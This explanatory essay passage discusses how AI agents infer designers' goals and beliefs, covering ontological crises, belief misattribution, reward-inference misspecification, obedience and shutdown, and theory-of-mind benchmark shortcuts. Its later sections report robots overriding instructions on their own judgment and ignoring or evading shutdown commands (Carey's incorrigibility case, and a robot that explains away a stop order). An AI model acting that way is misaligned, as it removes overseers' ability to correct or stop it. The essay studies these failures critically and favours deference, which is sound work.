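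Abram Demski's reply to Wentworth, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), starts with the objection that if there are no ghosts, nobody has to worry about whether they are happy. A person's beliefs may also include how she would change her mind if she learned the truth, and an agent that can infer this can work out what to do.

Demski therefore imagines someone who believes she should be honest, work hard and not murder her relatives because this keeps her ancestors' ghosts happy. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she might keep these values and drop the explanation. She might instead drop every value she had explained by ghosts, and be left with things like physical pleasure and beauty. Or she might try to work out which values she would have reached anyway. She would eventually react in some way, but she doesn't trust in advance that her reaction would be good,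 so Demski concludes that she needs philosophical help.

A commenter replied that most of a person's values don't really depend on ghosts, so she would go on protecting her family. This is plausible and makes the problem smaller, but the helper still has to decide what to do about the values that did depend on ghosts.

Demski also doubts that the helper should look for the closest translation. His example is depression, which many psychologists regard as a set of mutually reinforcing problems with no single hidden cause. Suppose people couldn't understand this, and a helper understood it but had no variable for "depression". There might be no good translation, and people might have no reason to accept the best one available. The helper also shouldn't simply try to convince them that depression has been cured. Demski suggests that it should use models that people trust to track depression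 well, perhaps better than they can themselves, as we already trust a good psychiatrist to do.

Relying on a designer's own standard for choosing an expert works less well when the goal is about ghosts. A designer who believes in ghosts may think that a medium tracks the ghosts' moods best, so her standard depends on the same false belief.

A review posted below Wentworth's article suggests instead treating a person's model as a starting point that she expects to refine. Her goal would refer to a loosely specified core model, and each more detailed hypothesis would include a map back to that core. A world without ghosts easily fits a core that contains only "the family's dead", but if the core contains ghosts with moods, every hypothesis must include something that maps to a ghost. The approach therefore works only if her original goal was loose enough.

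### Incense for the ancestors

To compare the possible answers, suppose a designer rewards a household robot for pleasing her ancestors' ghosts. She expects it to burn incense every evening. She thinks the ghosts are pleased 90 percent of the time when it does and 10 percent when it doesn't. The smoke makes her grandson cough. If pleased ghosts are worth 1 to her, an evening of coughing is worth −0.3. The robot knows there are no ghosts.

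If the robot applies her goal directly to its own model, the ghosts are never pleased, so only the cough matters and it burns no incense. (Even the linear translation that Lang and Forré define would need something to stand for pleased ghosts, with a real strength of zero.)

De Blanc's method gives the opposite answer because it preserves the designer's false belief along with her goal. The mapping that best reproduces her predictions treats "incense burning" as a 90 percent chance of pleased ghosts and "no incense" as a 10 percent chance. Burning incense therefore gains 0.8, which outweighs the cough, so the robot lights it every evening.

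The robot might instead pursue a goal about something that both models contain, but they share many things, including incense, the family's graves, and her belief that the ghosts are happy. Williams's rule excludes the incense if she wants it only for the ghosts' sake. The robot could maintain her belief by faking signs from the ghosts, but she wanted them to be happy, not just to believe that they were. It could also tend the graves without making any smoke. That is a good choice if she would still respect the dead after losing her belief in the ghosts, but the robot can't learn whether she would by comparing models of the environment.

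*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) offers a way to limit how much of a goal has to change. It splits a utility function into one term per variable, and each term depends on that variable's direct effects. If something cuts a variable off from its causes, only the terms for those causes need revising. In this example, the robot would still have to work out the new value of incense, but it could leave the value of the grandson's health alone.

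It could try to predict what the designer would want if she knew the facts. Similarly, *full-information accounts* in philosophy define a person's good roughly as what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her (Norlin 1995, reviewing work by Connie Rosati). In an example from Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), retold in *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016), a dehydrated tourist named Lonnie can drink milk or water. Milk would make him feel worse and water would make him feel better, whatever he believes.

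Lonnie's case is like the gin case, because learning the facts changes what he should drink but not his wish to feel well. Learning the facts about ghosts, however, could change what the designer wants. Suppose she might keep the incense as a family custom, worth 0.5 an evening to her, or lose all interest in it. The robot should burn it only if the probability that she would keep the custom is above 60 percent, but it could hardly predict such a personal reaction precisely enough to tell 55 percent from 65 percent.

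The answer also depends on whether the informed designer is choosing for herself or for her uninformed self. She might see no point in incense for herself but want her uninformed self to have its comfort. In Railton's account, the informed person advises her actual self, so she would recommend the incense if its comfort outweighed the cough. Rosati objects to full-information accounts on the grounds that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. If learning the truth made the designer indifferent to her ancestors, it isn't clear why that indifference should guide a robot that works for her now.

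The robot can avoid much of this guesswork by asking her whether she would still want the incense if there were no ghosts. She can answer this without first giving up her belief, as with the question about making tea without water. She may say yes, because her mother always burned it. If she says no but insists that the ghosts are real, the robot has learned what she wants, even though they still disagree about the facts.

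The person in Demski's example might be unable to answer, or might not trust her first answer. She would need time to think, but the robot would have to act that evening. If the cough is mild, burning the incense for a few more days is a reasonable default, since it has little downside and she can stop it at any time. If the smoke could send her grandson to the hospital, the robot should stop at once.

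Finally, there may be no fact about what her goal implies in a world without ghosts. Wei Dai takes seriously the possibility that some ontological crises have no solution. In a discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant says that a definition of "diamond" needn't settle whether a diamond survives being taken apart and reassembled molecule by molecule. *On the limits of idealized values* discusses the view that something is valuable to a person *because* an idealized version of her would favor it. On that view, if equally good ways of informing the designer would lead her to different conclusions, no further fact makes one of them correct.

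The robot could still reject any option that is worse under every acceptable interpretation. For example, it shouldn't burn smoky incense if a smokeless kind would suit her just as well. Where the interpretations conflict, the robot would still have a reason to ask her, even though she would have no hidden preference for it to discover. By answering, she would decide what her goal should now mean.

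## When the agent gets the designer's beliefs wrong

The household robot was right that its designer believed in ghosts. Suppose instead that she burned incense because the smell reminded her of her grandmother, and spoke of pleasing the ancestors only as a figure of speech. A robot that stopped burning it because ghosts don't exist would take away something she enjoyed. It would have committed *belief misattribution*, which means assigning a designer a belief she did not hold. Any agent that interprets a reward through its designer's beliefs can make this mistake, because it has to attribute beliefs to her.

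### One behavior, many explanations

Watching people more closely does not remove this risk. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns her reward into behavior. The planner includes her biases, her forgetfulness and her false beliefs. An observer sees only her behavior π, and a pair of planner and reward fits if

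p(R) = π

For any behavior π and any reward, there is a planner p that produces π from that reward. To prove this theorem, let p produce π whatever the reward is. More data about the designer's behavior would not help an observer infer her reward, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

Many pairs therefore fit the designer who penalized the corridor:

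- She wants a dry parcel, thinks the corridor is wet, and reasons well.
- She wants a wet parcel, thinks the corridor is wet, and always picks the option she expects to serve her worst.
- She wants nothing at all and penalizes corridors by reflex.
- She wants only to write this penalty, and does whatever satisfies her at once.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the other explanations are at most slightly more complicated than the first, though most people would choose the first and might call the others needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A program that contains any fitting pair can apply p to R to get the behavior. With a few more instructions, it can print a pair that explains the behavior as a reflex, or as a desire to do exactly that. The programs for these empty explanations are therefore never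 much longer than the shortest program for a pair that fits. The pair for the perverse designer, who wants a wet parcel and works against herself, needs only two more minus signs than the pair for the sensible one.

The explanation we would accept is probably longer, because it has to describe the mistakes people actually make. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would need to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the rest depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest. But a preference for simplicity isn't enough to reject the perverse designer.

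People still judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behavior, and that they could not have learned these *normative assumptions* from observing behavior alone.

### What changes when only the beliefs are unknown

Gong and Zhang, who inferred people's goals and beliefs from their ratings of robots, reply that the proof applies only when the reasoning process is unknown. Their method assumes a fixed process, in which the person works out what the robot should do, given her goal and beliefs, and rates it accordingly. Each combination of goal and beliefs implies particular ratings, so an observer can't make a bad combination fit the actual ratings by changing the process.

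In the corridor example, if we assume the designer usually picks the penalty she expects to work, a well-informed designer who wants a dry parcel would have only a 0.047 probability of penalizing the corridor. If her reasoning could take any form, that combination of beliefs and goal would explain the penalty as well as any other.

Holding the process fixed also lets evidence about one goal inform inferences about another. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner can respond to each reward differently, with no connection between the responses, so we learn nothing about how someone would pursue an empty corridor from seeing how she pursues a dry parcel. With a fixed process, her belief that the corridor is wet affects her plans for both goals. This is why tasks with known goals were so useful for estimating what users thought a machine's controls did.

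However, unrestricted beliefs can be almost as flexible as an unrestricted planner. For any goal that ranks one state above another, we can make any behavior look sensible by supposing that the person thinks each action she takes leads to the better state and every other action to the worse one. Swapping the two states in those beliefs makes the same behavior look sensible for the opposite goal. Few people hold such beliefs, but the observer needs a prior to rule them out. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that learning beliefs as well as rewards makes the usual ambiguity worse.

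### Mistakes about mistakes

An agent may see a mistake where there was none. Suppose the designer penalizes the dry corridor because patients are asleep along it. The robot has an old report saying that the corridor was wet, assumes that she read it and penalized the corridor for that reason, and wheels the parcel past the patients' doors. The better an agent's record of what people have been told, the more often it will find an outdated fact that could make an instruction look like a mistake.

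The agent may also miss a real mistake. If the robot with the prior of 0.8 on "dry parcel" never considers that the designer could be wrong, the penalty lowers that probability to 0.17. If she does want a dry parcel, the robot would have inferred her goal more accurately by ignoring the penalty.

An agent may correctly detect that its designer is mistaken but misidentify the false belief. Suppose a woman wrongly thinks her cellar is damp, so she tells her robot not to store her books there. The robot knows she is wrong about the cellar, but thinks she wrongly believes it has no lock. It infers that she is worried about theft and moves the books to a locked shed with a leaking roof.

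The agent may also rely on a belief that the designer has since corrected. The designer may have thought the corridor was wet on Monday, when she wrote the penalty, and learned on Tuesday that it was dry. If she kept the penalty because patients had moved in that morning, a robot that interprets it using Monday's belief will ignore a decision she made knowing the corridor was dry. The relevant belief is the one she held when she last decided to write or keep the penalty. If she learned the truth but forgot that the penalty existed, the relevant belief is still Monday's.

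Finally, an agent may infer a false belief when the designer's behavior actually came from haste, a bias or short-sighted planning. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a simulated person who plans only four steps ahead. She goes to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. An algorithm that assumes she looks further ahead concludes that she values the nearby reward nearly as much as the distant one, or more. An algorithm that looks for false beliefs might instead conclude that she thinks something blocks the way to the larger reward. Telling her that the way is clear would not change her choice.

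### How sure the robot must be

The delivery robot can calculate how likely a mistake must be before it should override the penalty. Suppose that four designers in five want a dry parcel and the rest want an empty corridor. Let q be the probability, before the robot sees the penalty, that the designer has the wet and dry routes the wrong way round. After the penalty, the odds that she wants a dry parcel are

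4·(0.047 + 0.906q)/0.953

The factor of 4 comes from the prior. The rest compares how often designers with each goal would penalize the corridor. If getting a parcel wet is as bad as using the corridor wrongly, the robot should take the corridor when these odds exceed 1, meaning when q is above 21 percent.

If waking patients is worse than delivering a wet parcel, the robot needs to be surer.

| Harm of wrongly using the corridor, compared with a wet parcel | Probability of a mistake above which the robot should override the penalty |
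|---|---|
| The same | 21% |
| Twice as bad | 47% |
| Three times as bad | 74% |
| Four times as bad or more | Never |

The last row applies even to a robot that is certain of the mistake. Such a robot learns nothing from the penalty, so it keeps its prior odds of 4 to 1. If wrongly using the corridor is ten times as bad as a wet parcel, the robot needs odds of more than 10 to 1 to override the penalty, so on this evidence it should never do so, however good its model of her beliefs.

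The table assumes that higher stakes don't make designers more careful. If they do, people who want the corridor empty will penalize it even more reliably, which strengthens the case for obeying.

A different kind of evidence, such as an objection from the designer, can change the decision. Suppose she sees the robot start across the wet yard and objects, which she is 19 times as likely to do if she wants a dry parcel. The robot should then switch to the corridor if, before she objected, it thought there was more than a 9 percent chance that she had made a mistake. This holds even if using the corridor wrongly would be ten times as bad.

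The robot can also choose the wrong route if it misjudges how often designers make mistakes. Suppose it thinks that half of them have the routes the wrong way round, when only a tenth do. It takes the corridor, although the probability that a designer who wrote this penalty wants a dry parcel is only 0.37. If a success is worth 3 points and the two failures are equally bad, it earns 1.1 points on average instead of 1.9. If it thinks that a tenth have the routes the wrong way round, when half do, it crosses the yard and earns 0.97 instead of 2.03. The two errors lose it about the same number of points. But if waking patients is ten times as bad as a wet parcel, the robot that overestimates how often designers make mistakes does 17 times as much expected harm as it would by obeying.

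### Small errors and large ones

An agent will never have a perfect model of its designer, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Research findings conflict, mainly because some studies examine the worst case and others examine typical cases.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases in 20 small random environments and measured how well an algorithm could infer their rewards. Some of these biases were false beliefs about the dynamics. For example, optimists overestimated the probability of good outcomes, and people with an *illusion of control* underestimated the role of chance. When the algorithm assumed that these people made only random errors, its inferences could be worse than its prior, like those of the robot that never considered a mistake.

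Knowing the type of bias often helped even when the algorithm assumed the wrong strength for that bias. An agent may therefore benefit from knowing that its designer is too optimistic about the robot, even if it doesn't know by how much.

With the right model, biased people could reveal more about their preferences than rational ones. In one grid, a rational person standing beside a hole moves away from it whichever of two rewards she prefers, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she likes better. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the algorithm gave the true reward a geometric mean probability of about 0.25, no better than guessing. For drivers who planned only three steps ahead, the geometric mean was about 0.50. The algorithm could use this information only because it had the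 right model of how the drivers planned.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* contains both a warning and a reassurance. The warning is a proof that a model of a person can be almost exactly right and still lead to a very wrong reward. The proof imagines someone who behaves as the model predicts except at precisely the actions the algorithm happens to observe. Such bad luck is unlikely, so the paper also looks for conditions under which small errors stay small. If a person's choices respond smoothly to her goals, in a sense the paper defines, then

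average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c)·D

Here c measures how sharply her choices distinguish between goals, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her real choices and the modeled ones. For an error in her assumed beliefs about the dynamics,

D ≤ 2·|A|·R_max·Δ/(1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward, γ the discount factor, and Δ the largest total error in the probabilities she assigns to an action's outcomes.

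The error in the reward therefore grows at most in proportion to the error in the beliefs, but the factor may be huge. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit on D is 800 times Δ. If the agent is wrong by one percentage point about how she divides probability between two outcomes, Δ is 0.02 and the limit is 16. A divergence of 16 would mean that the model typically underestimated the probability of her actual choices by a factor of about nine million, so the limit alone guarantees little.

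The experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played a version of Lunar Lander while an algorithm tried to infer where they wanted to land. The players tended to misjudge the effect of gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of the players' real behavior into the algorithm's model, its estimates of the landing site steadily improved. This is evidence that better models help in practice, although the unknown goal was a single number and the players' mistake was easy to see in how they flew.

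*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats two rewards as either equivalent or not, so its analysis can't distinguish a small error from a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an algorithm that assumes slightly wrong dynamics isn't guaranteed to learn a nearly correct reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. At 0.5, you can infer almost nothing about one reward from the other. For all the standard models of behavior, any error in the assumed dynamics, however small, can lead to a learned reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the intended one.

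Suppose, for example, that a robot can cross a bridge or stay put. To the designer, a successful crossing is worth 1,000 points, a failed one is worth −1,000, and staying put is worth 0. She thinks the chance of success is 51 percent, so she expects to gain 20 points and sends the robot across. The real chance is 49 percent, so crossing loses 20 points on average. An algorithm that assumes she knows the real chance will conclude that she values crossing at about +20. An error of two percentage points is enough to reverse the sign because the large possible gain and loss nearly cancel in the average.

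Most goals are not so finely balanced, but a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such rewards in advance might restore it, as long as the intended reward is not ruled out too. They also criticize the more optimistic paper for measuring the numerical distance between rewards. Multiplying a reward by a tiny number makes it numerically close to its own negative, even though the two still lead to opposite behavior.

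An agent can test how much its plan depends on its estimate of the designer's beliefs by changing the estimate slightly and seeing whether the plan changes. If a shift of two percentage points would reverse the plan, the agent shouldn't rely on that estimate.

### When the agent explains away a correction

Disobeying an order is useful if the robot has correctly identified a better way to serve the person's goal. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that learns a person's preferences from the orders she repeatedly gives it. They prove that if the robot's model is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that obeys every order. If her orders are sometimes wrong, it does better, but only by disobeying some of them.

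The designer's errors in this model are random, and the robot averages them out over many orders. But a false belief makes her repeat the same error, so the robot may never detect the error from her orders.

The results change when the robot's model lacks something the designer cares about, because the robot can mistake the missing goal for a false belief of hers. A robot with missing features obeys too little, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more than it otherwise would. Suppose the delivery robot has never considered that anyone might want the corridor empty, and starts with a 10 percent probability that the designer is mistaken. After the penalty, that probability rises to 69 percent, because the robot has no other good explanation. If its model instead gave the empty-corridor goal a prior probability of 20 percent, the figure would be 32 percent.

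Milli and colleagues note that a robot that adopts whichever preferences make a person's orders most probable should almost always follow that person's first order. They propose that if no preferences in its model could justify that order, the robot should take this as a sign that the model is probably missing something and become more obedient.

The same problem affects shutdown commands. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that guarantees like those Milli and colleagues prove require the robot to have the right probabilities for the person's goals. He describes a game in which a robot has a 10 percent chance of containing a sign error in its reward. In half of those cases, the error leads it to take an action that makes the person lose 50 points. This lowers the game's average value by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points she could gain at best. Letting her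 order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot is sure it knows better and ignores her.

If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, she can average 0.9 points, because the command no longer passes through the faulty part. But the advantage disappears if the robot has both the ability and a reason to avoid situations where she can give the command.

A model of the designer's beliefs can cause the same trouble without any bug. Suppose the delivery robot assumes that the designer had a 50 percent chance of being mistaken and that four in five designers want dry parcels, so it overrides the penalty and enters the corridor. From her desk, the designer tells it to stop. She would do that with probability 0.95 if she wanted the corridor empty, and with the same probability if she wanted a dry parcel and still thought the corridor was wet. Her command therefore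 lowers the probability that she wants a dry parcel only from 0.68 to 0.67. A robot that acts on its best guess will keep going, because it can attribute both the penalty and the command to the same mistaken belief.

The robot should stop first and then tell her that the corridor is dry. We can suppose that, if she believes this, she would still want the robot out of the corridor with probability 0.95 if she wanted the corridor empty and 0.05 if she wanted a dry parcel. If she does still want it out, the probability of "dry parcel" falls to about 0.10. Stopping takes a few minutes, and it lets her correct the robot even when its model of her is wrong.

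### Testing whether language models track beliefs

Many agents will rely on a language model to work out what people believe. Researchers often test this ability with stories like the Sally-Anne task, but high scores can be misleading if the questions can be answered without thinking about anyone's mind. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, looked for such shortcuts. They asked a language model to study sample questions and propose simple rules, then tested each rule on other questions. They also checked whether superficial features, such as an answer's length, revealed which answer was correct.

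Four of the eight question sets examined had serious shortcuts. One set, Hi-ToM, asks about beliefs nested up to four deep, such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. A single rule, naming the place where the object was when the first person in the chain left the scene, correctly answered 95 percent of its questions and 99 percent of the most deeply nested ones.

Training on such questions can make a model worse on other tests. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on one flawed set, improved on that set from 62 percent to between 94 and 96 percent, depending on the training method, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 44 percent to about 35 percent.

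Questions about beliefs were especially prone to shortcuts, and questions about intentions less so. This matters for interpreting rewards, because an agent that infers its designer's beliefs from when she left the building will attribute to her a belief she has dropped if someone phones to tell her what has changed since.

The same study also found that training improves models' performance. On a set of stories without detected shortcuts, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 46 percent before training. Training on correct answers raised this to 83 percent, and reinforcement learning that also had it write out its reasoning raised it to 89 percent. These were small models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The task is also easier than interpreting a reward, because the model is given the events and asked about one person's state of mind, while an agent interpreting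 a reward has to decide whether there was a mistake at all. Even when Sikes and Sreedharan gave models the user's mistaken version of the situation, the best model often failed to recover the user's full goal.

### Asking, informing and finding common ground

An agent that might be wrong about its designer's beliefs can ask what she wants, tell her the facts, or look for an action that is good under every belief she might plausibly hold. Each of these approaches protects against different errors.

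| The agent's error | Asking about her goal | Telling her the facts | Acting only where the candidate beliefs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sees a mistake where there was none | Her answer reveals the other goal | She repeats the instruction | Works if the agent also considers that she may be right |
| It misses a real mistake | Works, but the agent sees no reason to ask | Works, but the agent sees no reason to tell her | Works if her false belief is a candidate |
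| It gets the content of the mistake wrong | Works | May correct a belief she never held | Fails if her real belief is not a candidate |
| It uses a belief she has dropped | Works | Harmless, since she already knows | Works if her newer belief is a candidate |
| It blames a belief for haste, bias or short planning | Works if she takes more care over her answer | Doesn't help | Fails if every candidate assumes she reasoned carefully |

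Asking the designer works in the most cases because the agent doesn't have to diagnose which of her beliefs was wrong. The woman with the books can say that she wants them kept dry even if the robot has never considered damp. But the robot has to ask about the outcome she wants, not about the cellar.

The hardest error to catch is failing to notice that the designer is mistaken, because an agent that is sure the designer knows the facts expects to learn nothing by mentioning them. It could still routinely report the facts its plan depends on, at least when an error would have serious consequences. It can send a message such as "the yard is flooded, so the parcel will get wet" without working out what the designer believes.

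Choosing an action that is acceptable under every candidate belief is useful when nobody is available to answer questions. Suppose the delivery robot finds a covered path around the building. The path takes longer, so a delivery that way is worth 2 points instead of 3, but it keeps the parcel dry and the corridor empty. If the robot assumes a 50 percent chance of a mistake and four designers in five want dry parcels, the corridor is worth 2.03 points on average. The path is worth only 0.03 points less, and its value doesn't depend on whether the robot is right about the designer.

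The same approach can help with requests that rest on a false premise. Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete a folder because everything in it is already on her new drive, but the assistant finds three files that aren't. She may not know they're missing, or she may have left them out because she no longer needs them. The assistant can copy the three files to the new drive, delete the folder and tell her what it did. If she didn't want the files, she can delete them in a few seconds. But if she left them out because they're confidential and the new drive is shared, copying them would be a mistake. An assistant that hadn't thought of this would wrongly conclude that copying them was fine whatever the reason they were missing.

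Sometimes no action suits every candidate and the agent can't reach anyone, so it needs a default. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has treated instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. "Ordinarily" allows exceptions, so the delivery robot would respect the penalty unless it had good evidence of a mistake, such as a record showing that the designer wrote the penalty before the corridor dried. But if waking patients would be ten times as bad as a wet parcel, even that record would not justify using the corridor, and the robot should wait or cross the yard.
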